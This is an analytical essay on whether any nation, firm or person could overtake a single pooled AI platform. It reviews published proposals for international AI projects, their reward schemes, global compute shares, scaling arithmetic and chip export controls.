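# Could any nation, firm or individual outpace a single AI platform that pools the world's resources?

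## What exactly is being claimed, and what would count as outpacing the platform?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies compete to develop advanced artificial intelligence. Some AI governance researchers have proposed that governments and firms instead pool their computers, money, staff, data and research results in one organisation or network. Each contributor would receive a payment, an ownership share or a right of access that reflected its contribution. "The platform" means any organisation or network of this kind, none of which exists yet.

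The safety case for a single AI platform depends on the claim that no outside country, company or person could overtake it if most of the world's AI effort went into it and it kept its results private. The platform could then work slowly, test its systems and hold back the dangerous ones, because nobody else would be about to release something stronger.

Written out, the argument has five premises:

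1. Pooling gives the platform more of the inputs to AI progress than any rival has.
2. Contribution rewards keep members in and draw outsiders in.
3. One combined effort turns inputs into progress at least as well as several rival efforts would.
4. The platform is closed, so outsiders do not get its results.
5. Capability accumulates, so the platform's lead lasts or grows.

Therefore no outsider can overtake the platform. A safety plan then needs a further step:

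6. Outsiders who cannot overtake the platform cannot cause a catastrophe.

The full argument is a reconstruction. Various authors state pieces of it, often with doubts attached, and they have quite different projects in mind.

### What goes into an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a comparatively short program that uses them. Developers find the weights through training, in which the model makes predictions about a huge body of data and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning the processing power of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes far less per question, but a developer with millions of users, or with thousands of copies working at once, needs a lot of compute for that too.

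Anyone who gets a model's weights can run it without training it. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

Besides compute, progress depends on algorithms, data and skilled staff. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of how money becomes performance. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h describes how much processing a dollar buys. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), where f_a describes the efficiency of the algorithms. As both functions improve, a fixed sum buys a better model each year (the performance effect), and a model of fixed quality costs less each year (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost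 over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their model assumes that data is plentiful, and Pilz and colleagues add that a big compute budget guarantees little without talented researchers to use it.

### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 has the clearest published support. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, lists a larger lead over competitors as a possible benefit of combining several countries' resources. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) The proposal is to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, in order to be "decisively ahead". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct government control and suggests that monopolising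 the necessary compute could amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere, where the frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the more the participants invest in a joint project, the less likely it is that one of them is hiding another of similar size.

The premise is ambiguous, though. It could mean that the platform has more resources than any single rival, or more than all its rivals combined. The difference matters because rivals can pool their resources too. A platform with 40 per cent of the world's compute might beat every outsider individually and still trail a coalition of them all.

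The 2026 note from Forethought is again the fullest source for premise 2. In the project it describes, members would invest and receive equity. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would also get some equity, along with cheap, restricted access to the AI. This is meant to give outsiders less reason to steal or race. But the plan does not rely on rewards alone, since members would have to ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop would lose AI-related trade. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes making outside development of advanced AI illegal, predicts that exclusive resources would attract the best researchers.

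There is much less support for premise 3. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says that merging all Western compute should, at first glance, speed up progress. But it adds that a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, that China might try to obstruct it, and that having fewer projects could mean less innovation. It does not reach a conclusion on the net effect.

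AI companies already try to do what premise 4 describes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the reason, which was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". But keeping results secret is difficult, and premise 4 is also in tension with premise 2, because results can leak from each new member and rewarding members with access means sharing something with them. Forethought concedes in the 2026 note that more participants could make information security harder.

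The sources for premise 5 mostly discuss national economies or AI systems in general, so applying them to a platform requires some extrapolation. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. The larger one pulls away only if growth rates rise with size, which Forethought considers plausible after AGI. Forethought takes most seriously the objection that laggards can copy what the leader had to discover. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), raises two more objections. The leader may hit a bottleneck while those behind are still advancing, and rivals may make the same discoveries through their own research, which secrecy cannot prevent.

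A commenter in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is far more confident in premises 4 and 5. The commenter argues that once AIs do the research, no humans will know the secrets, so leaks and spying will mostly stop. Even a small nation with a large enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. If that is right, premise 5 would favour whoever was ahead when the process began, which might not be the platform even if the platform was the biggest.

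### Three things an outsider might aim at

The argument's conclusion is about overtaking, which means building a system more capable than the platform's best system at that moment. Capability here means general capability, above all at AI research, because that research leads to further progress. An outsider that led in protein design but trailed in everything else would not have outpaced the platform.

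Matching the level the platform reached months or years ago is easier, and published comparisons between open-weight and proprietary models usually measure this. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap for cybersecurity skills. Neither figure shows that a follower is about to take the lead, because a follower can stay the same distance behind indefinitely.

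An outsider might also aim for a fixed level of capability, one sufficient for a particular harm such as designing a biological weapon. That level doesn't move as the platform advances, so the access effect brings it within reach of more and more people, even while the performance effect keeps the biggest investors ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, and that those capabilities will then spread.

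The image-classifier figures give a rough idea of the speed. The cost fell from $1,000 to $5 in four years, halving about every six months. If a dangerous capability first cost $1 billion to train and the cost then fell at the same rate, someone with $1 million could train it about five years later. Costs might fall more slowly, especially if a closed platform withheld the best algorithms. But the estimate does not depend on how much the platform itself progresses over those five years. And if someone published or stole the weights, an outsider would need only enough compute to run the model.

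Step 6 therefore does not follow from the previous conclusion. It needs an extra assumption, for instance that the platform's stronger systems can protect everyone against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a better model may find a flaw before a weaker model can exploit it. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, which may greatly favour attackers.

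Staying ahead is also different from being able to dominate, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls having a decisive strategic advantage. By his 2014 definition, an actor has this advantage when its lead in technology and its other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A platform could keep its lead for decades without reaching that point. Wu gives the example of the United States, which had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union and still could not dominate it. Wu also observes that a rival needs only enough capability to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire.

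### The same gap as a time lag and as a capability ratio

People measure an outsider's distance from the frontier in two ways, which can give very different impressions. The time lag is how long ago the leader reached the outsider's current capability. The capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the outsider's, on some stated measure.

One such measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50 per cent. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of leading models doubled about every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024.

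Suppose the platform and an outsider both improve at the fastest of these rates, with the outsider 180 days behind. Task length doubles twice in 180 days, so when the outsider's best system can manage a two-hour task, the platform's can manage an eight-hour one. In general, if the lag is L days and the doubling time is d days, the ratio of the task lengths is 2^(L/d). The table also shows the lag that corresponds to a fourfold ratio.

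| Doubling time | Ratio, if the lag is 180 days | Lag, if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 | 392 days |
| 131 days | 2.6 | 262 days |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 178 days |
| 45 days (hypothetical) | 16 | 90 days |

The last row shows a hypothetical in which the pace doubles once more. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives some reason to consider it, describing Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Growth in time horizons may not have sped up by the same factor.

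The ratio also depends heavily on what is measured. If two systems score 90 and 80 out of 100, the ratio of their scores is about 1.1, but the ratio of their errors is 2. Similarly, a fourfold time horizon does not mean four times the power to do harm or make money. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

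When an outsider is aiming at a fixed dangerous level of capability, the lag matters most, because it is the time everyone else has to prepare after the platform first finds the capability. When the platform and an outsider compete directly, the ratio seems to be the better measure, though nobody knows what ratio would be decisive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued in 2019 that when technological progress speeds up, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he still defends the first claim but says the second rested on confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. If two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three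 seconds. Research that everybody can use is like a wind that blows equally on both cars. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks dramatically.

Much depends on how complete the pooling is. A platform that employed most of the world's AI researchers and published nothing would deprive rivals of most of the research that helps them catch up. If it pooled less, or its work leaked, rivals could still draw on that research, and the platform's lead in months could shrink as progress sped up, even if it made no mistakes.

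### Why the answer matters

Developers who fear a close rival have a reason to skimp on safety. A bigger lead weakens that reason, and Forethought argues in the 2024 note that it would let the leader slow down at the crucial stage between human-level and superintelligent AI. The lead need not be permanent. In the 2026 note, Forethought suggests that pauses of only a few months could be very valuable, and a lead long enough for those is much weaker than the one in the argument's conclusion. Mistakenly believing in such a lead would be dangerous. If the platform paused on the strength of premises 1 to 5 and one of them was false, the least careful outsider could move ahead. Creating the platform might also prompt China to centralise its own AI development, which might leave the lead no larger than before.

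The argument about misuse by small groups depends on step 6. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* lists help with novel biological weapons as one risk, alongside loss of control over powerful systems and upsets to the international balance of power that lead to military escalation. A small group is very unlikely to overtake a platform that holds most of the world's advanced chips, but it would not need to do so to release a pathogen.

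Concentrated power is the one danger that gets worse if the claim is true. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that centralising control of AI in one organisation could increase the risk of an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolising it. Forethought's 2024 note describes most effects of merging Western projects as uncertain, but tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. Forethought's 2026 note, which favours an international project, proposes to limit this danger by giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres, and giving each country part of the encrypted weights.

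## Who has proposed such a platform, and how would it reward contributors?

Published designs for a pooled AI project disagree about what a contributor should get back, and about whether outsiders may compete at all.

The argument depends heavily on whether outsiders may compete. A platform with competitors has to earn its lead, for example through more chips, better researchers or better-kept secrets. But if governments outlawed its competitors, it could be slow and badly run and still own the best AI in the world, as long as everyone obeyed the law.

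### A contest and a licensing scheme

A 2018 contest run by the Prague company GoodAI was an early source of ideas. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists two problems for entrants to address: developers in a race may neglect safety, and a select few may keep the benefits. Later proposals often tackle both, using pooling to end the race and some form of reward to spread the gains. The contest drew 59 submissions. GoodAI's founder, Marek Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, announced six winners, who shared $15,000. Kesavan Athimoolam's *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race* took one of the three top prizes, and the runners-up included a proposal for a guild of AI engineers. The judges thought no entry was a complete solution.

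A year later, Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, proposed a market in licences. In Carlson's scheme, a developer who invents a useful algorithm licenses it to others instead of publishing it, and they license their own inventions in return. A distributed ledger, or blockchain, is a record of transactions that many computers hold and none can change alone. Here it records who has used what. Smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically, enforce the rules. Eventually AIs would take out licences too, at first from people and later from each other.

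Contributors would receive whatever the market will pay for their technology, plus the chance to license what others have made. Anyone who used the technology for force or fraud would face "social ostracism", meaning that the rest of society would deny them resources.

Carlson wants many competing developers rather than a single platform, partly because spies and special interests find it easier to infiltrate or capture a central authority. The scheme would struggle to protect algorithms, because they are ideas. A ledger can show that someone broke a licence, but it can't undo what they learned. Carlson would encrypt the software modules, which would help prevent copying but wouldn't stop someone else from independently having the same idea.

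### Projects for countries to join

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes giving one highly secure facility a legal monopoly. Member states would support the facility and require their cloud companies to refuse any outside training run above a set size. In return, they would share the benefits "equitably". The earliest benefits would probably be scientific results such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Profits from general-purpose systems might follow. But a state's share would not depend on how much it contributed, so MAGIC lacks the reward for contributing that premise 2 relies on. Members might not have access to the consortium's internal research either.

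*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement as one way to relax an existing agreement. Countries that have already restricted frontier AI could let a single global project go ahead while keeping the restrictions on everyone else. The project could then spend more on safety without fear of a competitor, although it might become very powerful compared with any one member state.

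Forethought's international project has the most detailed scale of rewards. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and eight other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent would go to the countries that stopped frontier training, half split equally and half by population.

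Investors would receive profits in proportion to their stakes. Member countries would also get votes and the right to buy frontier chips, while companies would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and nobody cast votes for those shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 68 per cent of the vote. That is just over the two-thirds majority required for major decisions, such as whether to release model weights. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the same note leaves out this condition.

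Other authors take CERN as their model, the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member countries jointly pay for expensive instruments. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, imagines a growing coalition of companies and countries that would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work on safety together. Only after that would they combine their computers, staff and algorithms to take AI far beyond human level and distribute versions of it around the world. He puts security first because, without it, thieves would probably steal whatever the coalition invented.

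Members would join in small steps. One company might commit 1 per cent of its compute, another would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent. They could also sign pledges that took effect only once enough others had signed. Brundage is vaguer about what members would get in return, mentioning prestige, chip sales, a say in the project's decisions and protection from harsher regulation. He leaves the commercial terms open, including which inventions companies could sell and which the project would give away.

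In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The main reward is access to advanced chips. A linked agreement would stop countries from importing the best chips unless an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Belfield expects cost to deter most outsiders anyway, because by 2030 a leading training run might use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 did, which would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

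*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership among mid-sized powers that have AI talent and money but cannot keep up with the United States or China alone. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but training it costs the same for ten million users as for a billion, so countries that share one training run each pay less. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff. One option, which follows CERN's system of proportional contributions, is to scale each member's licensing rights and access to the models according to what it put in. Firms in member countries would get cheap, guaranteed access. The blueprint assumes for illustration that members would license the models, but leaves open the option of releasing them openly.

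### A company that almost anyone could buy into

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, favors selling shares to contributors. In the version closest to a single platform, one American company develops AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide invest in it in return for votes and a share of the profits. "Open" refers to the shareholding, so the company could still keep its research secret, and the US government could require measures against spying.

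Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their share of the profits. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1 per cent of the shares belonged to the top class and the rest to the bottom class, the owners of that 1 per cent would cast about 91 per cent of the votes. The company might sell the classes with more votes only to citizens of countries that had accepted a set of rules on responsible AI. Everyone else could still buy one-vote shares and receive a share of the profits.

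This design is attractive because it relies on existing property law, which powerful people already want to protect. Bostrom thinks that foreign investors would have less reason to sabotage the company or race against it, since they would own part of it. However, selling shares would pool money but not research. To get its competitors' staff and algorithms, the company would have to buy the competitors, and Bostrom suggests that the US government could waive its competition rules to allow this.

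### Networks that pay but stay open

Some projects pay contributors while keeping everything open. CryptoSlate's *Utopia or dystopia?* describes Sentient's plan for a single platform on which thousands of independently built models and agents would compete and collaborate. Anyone could add their work, earn money from it and share in the ownership. Bittensor pays people in its own cryptocurrency for running AI models, and the amount depends on how other participants score the results. SingularityNET is a marketplace where developers sell AI services for tokens. Contributors can spend or sell the tokens, so the value of their earnings depends partly on whether other people want to hold them.

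Sentient's co-founder Himanshu Tyagi argues that everybody has some reasoning and information to contribute, so "There's no reason for a closed company to win. Open companies will win." Tyagi has an obvious interest in this being true, and his argument overlooks that a closed company can study everything an open network publishes and give nothing back. A closed company can also pay outsiders for their data and expertise, as AI companies already do.

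In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, SingularityNET founder Ben Goertzel has a different reason for backing decentralised development. He doubts that scaling up transformers, the standard design for language models, is a practical route to AGI. If another design needed far less compute, a platform's huge stock of chips would matter less. So far, though, the strongest models have come from companies that scaled up transformers.

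| Design | Pooled? | Closed? | Rewards contributors? | Excludes rivals by law or treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson | No, developers trade licences | Partly, licensees get access | Yes, licence fees | No |
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Yes | Yes | Shares benefits, but not by contribution | Yes, a global ban |
| Brundage | Yes, in stages | Partly, with secret weights and open debate about safety | Terms undecided | Undecided |
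| Belfield | Yes, among the US, allies and companies | Yes, at secure sites | Yes, chip access | Partly, through chip controls |
| Bostrom, one-company version | Money, plus any competitors it buys | Yes, except to investment | Yes, profits and votes | Partly, through rules that impede competitors |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Yes, among mid-sized powers | Undecided | Yes, perhaps licences and access in proportion | No |
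| Forethought | Yes | Yes | Yes, equity, votes and chip access | Yes, a ban among members and trade sanctions on others |
| Sentient, SingularityNET, Bittensor | Loosely | No | Yes, payments, tokens or ownership | No |

### Winning the lead or outlawing the competition

Brundage comes closest to saying that outsiders could not compete. If the project had a huge lead, he writes, small projects "couldn't succeed even if they completely disregarded safety". That is almost true by definition, but his argument that the lead would last is more substantial. The project would absorb ideas from all over the world and release only some of its own. Brundage finds it implausible that an outsider could overtake it, because that would take a discovery that nobody inside had made and that outweighed both the project's extra compute and all its other secrets.

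Brundage is less sure about China, which could have a competitive supply of chips within several years. He hopes that the project's larger pool of talent would then keep it ahead, but this depends on keeping the algorithms secret. He would tell each team only part of what the project knew, though he worries that so much secrecy might make the project impossible for outsiders to trust. Without secrecy, the project would have to rely on its compute.

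Carlson similarly claims that anyone who did without smart contracts would be too slow and inefficient to compete with those who used them. The claim is one line in a table of things that could go wrong, and it concerns a way of organising the market that any number of rival groups could adopt.

Forethought wants both a lead on merit and a ban. The lead would come from training runs three or ten times larger. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold each year. A rival whose spending followed that trend could afford the threefold run about 15 months late and the tenfold run a little over two and a half years late. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would shorten both delays. These leads are useful but far from permanent, and Forethought asks only for "at least a short-term monopoly".

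Bostrom's company would also get help from the state, to give it "a big lead". American rules could keep chips away from its American competitors. Those rules would not bind a Chinese developer, though export controls might slow one down. Bostrom accepts that China might run its own project even if it owned a large stake in the American one. He thinks share ownership might make the Chinese effort smaller or less urgent, but at present it would certainly not end it.

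Chip controls like Belfield's fall between a ban and fair competition, because outsiders may train whatever they like but cannot buy the hardware. Belfield acknowledges that the controls would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or better ways of training across scattered machines, made huge data centres unnecessary.

Abecassis and colleagues do not ask for a ban or promise that their partnership would take the lead. They say it "need not dominate the frontier" to be worth having, though they hope it might. If the United States led a platform, this partnership would be one of the outsiders trying to catch up. The two plans would also compete for some of the same members. Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan are founding members in Forethought's design, and they are the kind of mid-sized power that Abecassis and colleagues hope to bring together. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI",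 named after the European aircraft maker, among the threats that allies could use to make the United States share control.

MAGIC is at the other extreme, because it relies entirely on banning large training runs elsewhere. The consortium would try to build the safest models it could, and would stop whenever it couldn't prove they were safe. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* concedes that centralising the research might make it less innovative. It suggests outlawing outside training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that would have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. It does not discuss whether governments would agree to a ban. Forethought's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher.

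If one capable country refused to sign, or trained a model in secret, it could easily overtake MAGIC, which would be holding back on purpose. Someone who broke Forethought's ban would have a harder time, because they would start behind a project that had already paid for the largest training runs in the world and would need to find that much compute without anyone noticing.

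## Who could match the platform's resources?

No platform could hold most of the world's AI compute without the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. If every country except the United States joined a platform, it would have the remaining 28 per cent. Premise 1, that pooling gives the platform more of the inputs than any rival has, therefore depends largely on whether the United States joins.

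### Compute, money, power and people

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would supply the same processing power. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), puts the world total at 17.1 million.

Who controls the chips matters more than where they are. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Much of this compute is available to rent. OpenAI and Anthropic lease nearly all the hardware they use.

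Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

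These add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips worth about 16 million H100s were running at the time, so the five labs merged would have had roughly 38 per cent of the total. They would have had far more compute than any other AI developer, but less than the rest of the world combined. However, the rest of the world mostly used its chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see, running smaller developers' models, or work in biology and robotics.

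The leading labs' share of the world's compute is growing. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of it between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world made chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output.

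OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A single training run costs far less than this. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the most expensive run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They also projected that the leading cluster of chips would cost $20.6 billion in 2028, but a typical one-gigawatt data centre, the kind the largest companies are now building, already costs $38 billion, so their figures may be too low. Still, the final run is a small part of a lab's budget. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its users, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A rival that could afford to train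 one frontier model might not be able to afford the research needed to design it, let alone the next one.

China is the strongest single outsider if the platform is American. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI was using. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so they have less to reinvest. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that China had 15 per cent of world capacity, but that estimate covered only large clusters, so comparing it with the newer figures does not show that China's share has fallen.

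The European Union had about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues describe a plan for five "gigafactories" by 2027, which are publicly supported computing centres with over 100,000 specialised chips each. The EU has committed over €20 billion in total to these, its other AI centres and its public supercomputers. Twenty billion euros would not pay for one one-gigawatt data centre and is well short of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

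Adding other rich countries would make little difference. In the sample of large clusters that Abecassis and colleagues cite for October 2025, the six G7 members other than the United States together had a third as much compute as China and 7 per cent as much as the United States.

If the United States and China competed on electricity alone, an American platform would start behind, because China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and outside forecasters expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That much power is hard to find in one place, and companies have begun spreading out their sites and linking them.

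The platform would also struggle to monopolize skilled staff. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous, since it would include a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, but it does suggest that many of the best people could work elsewhere.

A rival wouldn't need many people. Anthropic's revenue reached $30 billion a year in the spring of 2026, at roughly $14 million per employee, which implies a staff of about 2,000. A few hundred good researchers can be enough to make a lab competitive, but even a very rich company may struggle without them. Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but appeared to lack enough leading researchers.

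### What a bigger share buys

Having more of every resource is useful only if it speeds up progress. Suppose a project's progress per year is proportional to its inputs raised to some power, β. If β is 1, doubling the inputs doubles the progress. If β is 0.5, a project needs four times the inputs to go twice as fast.

If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of inputs, a platform with 60 per cent of the world's inputs advances √(60/40), or about 1.22, times as fast as a united rival with the other 40 per cent. Against a rival with 10 per cent, it advances √(60/10), or about 2.45, times as fast.

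The two main reasons to expect β to be below 1 are that researchers duplicate each other's work and that the most promising ideas run out first. If ten teams look for a way to make training cheaper, several will probably try the same thing, and the tenth team will add less than the first did. A well-run platform could reduce the duplication by telling its teams what the others were doing, but it couldn't stop the most promising ideas from running out first.

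The other reason is that some steps have to be done in order. A team usually can't design its second experiment until it has seen the results of the first. If such steps take up a quarter of a project's time, no amount of money can make the project more than four times as fast. This limit is stricter than the square-root rule, under which a bigger budget always adds some speed.

The true exponent is uncertain, so it makes sense to try several. The last two columns use the actual distribution of compute, with an American platform holding 72 per cent of it.

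| β | 60% against 40% | 60% against 10% | 72% against 28% | 72% against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 2.45 | 1.60 | 2.68 |
| 0.75 | 1.36 | 3.83 | 2.03 | 4.40 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 2.57 | 7.20 |

In this table, a platform with 60 per cent of resources is at most 1.5 times as fast as a united rival, even with no diminishing returns. If the outsiders split into four groups of 10 per cent, the platform is more than 1.5 times as fast as each group, even at the lowest exponent.

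Suppose that everyone starts level, nobody copies anybody and β is 0.5. Each year, a united rival with 40 per cent falls another 2.2 months behind the platform, and a rival with 10 per cent falls another 7.1 months behind. To pause for six months without losing its lead, the platform would first have to build up that lead for about 2.7 years against the united rival, or 10 months against the smaller one.

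So premise 1 is much stronger if the outsiders stay divided. A full coalition of outsiders against an American platform seems unlikely, because it would have to include China and many American allies, and some of its chips would be in data centres that American companies own. China alone is the more realistic opponent.

But outsiders can combine their research without a formal agreement. If they publish their methods and release their models, each can build on the others' results and avoid repeating their failures, and together they might act more like one rival with 28 per cent than several small ones. The platform could also read what they published, and because their chips would remain separate, none of them could train a model as large as the whole group could.

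The formula probably overestimates very small rivals, because some discoveries only appear in large experiments, and a group that can't run those experiments will miss them. It underestimates rivals that have found ways to do well with less compute. It also combines all inputs into one measure, when a project with 72 per cent of the chips might have a much smaller share of the best researchers. Meta's difficulties suggest that the scarcest input can matter more than the average.

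### Keeping chips from rivals

A platform backed by governments could also increase its share by limiting what rivals get. Chips are the obvious input to withhold, because so few companies can make the best ones. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia, an American company that designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

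Withholding chips from outsiders quickly shrinks their share of the world's compute because the world's stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months provide about 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold. Outsiders who had 28 per cent of the world's compute and lost all access to new chips would have about 11 per cent after one year and under 5 per cent after two.

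The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. The controls on equipment may matter more in the long run. The think tank IFP, which supports the controls, says they cause the bottlenecks that prevent Huawei and other Chinese companies from making AI chips at scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, its output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

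That forecast depends on two shortages, which Epoch AI sets out separately. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. In 2028, Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get about 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its total computing output will be roughly 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make for it, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei hopes to make up for its less advanced factories by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip to use this technique is not due until 2030.

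The forecast also assumes that export controls stay in place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A platform that relied on export controls would therefore depend on several governments continuing to turn down a lot of money.

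Smugglers have already weakened the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

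Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which was legal. A company in Beijing could train a model on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing anything. On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule to prevent this. BIS (2026) presented the rule as making limits on remote access consistent with existing limits on physical shipments.

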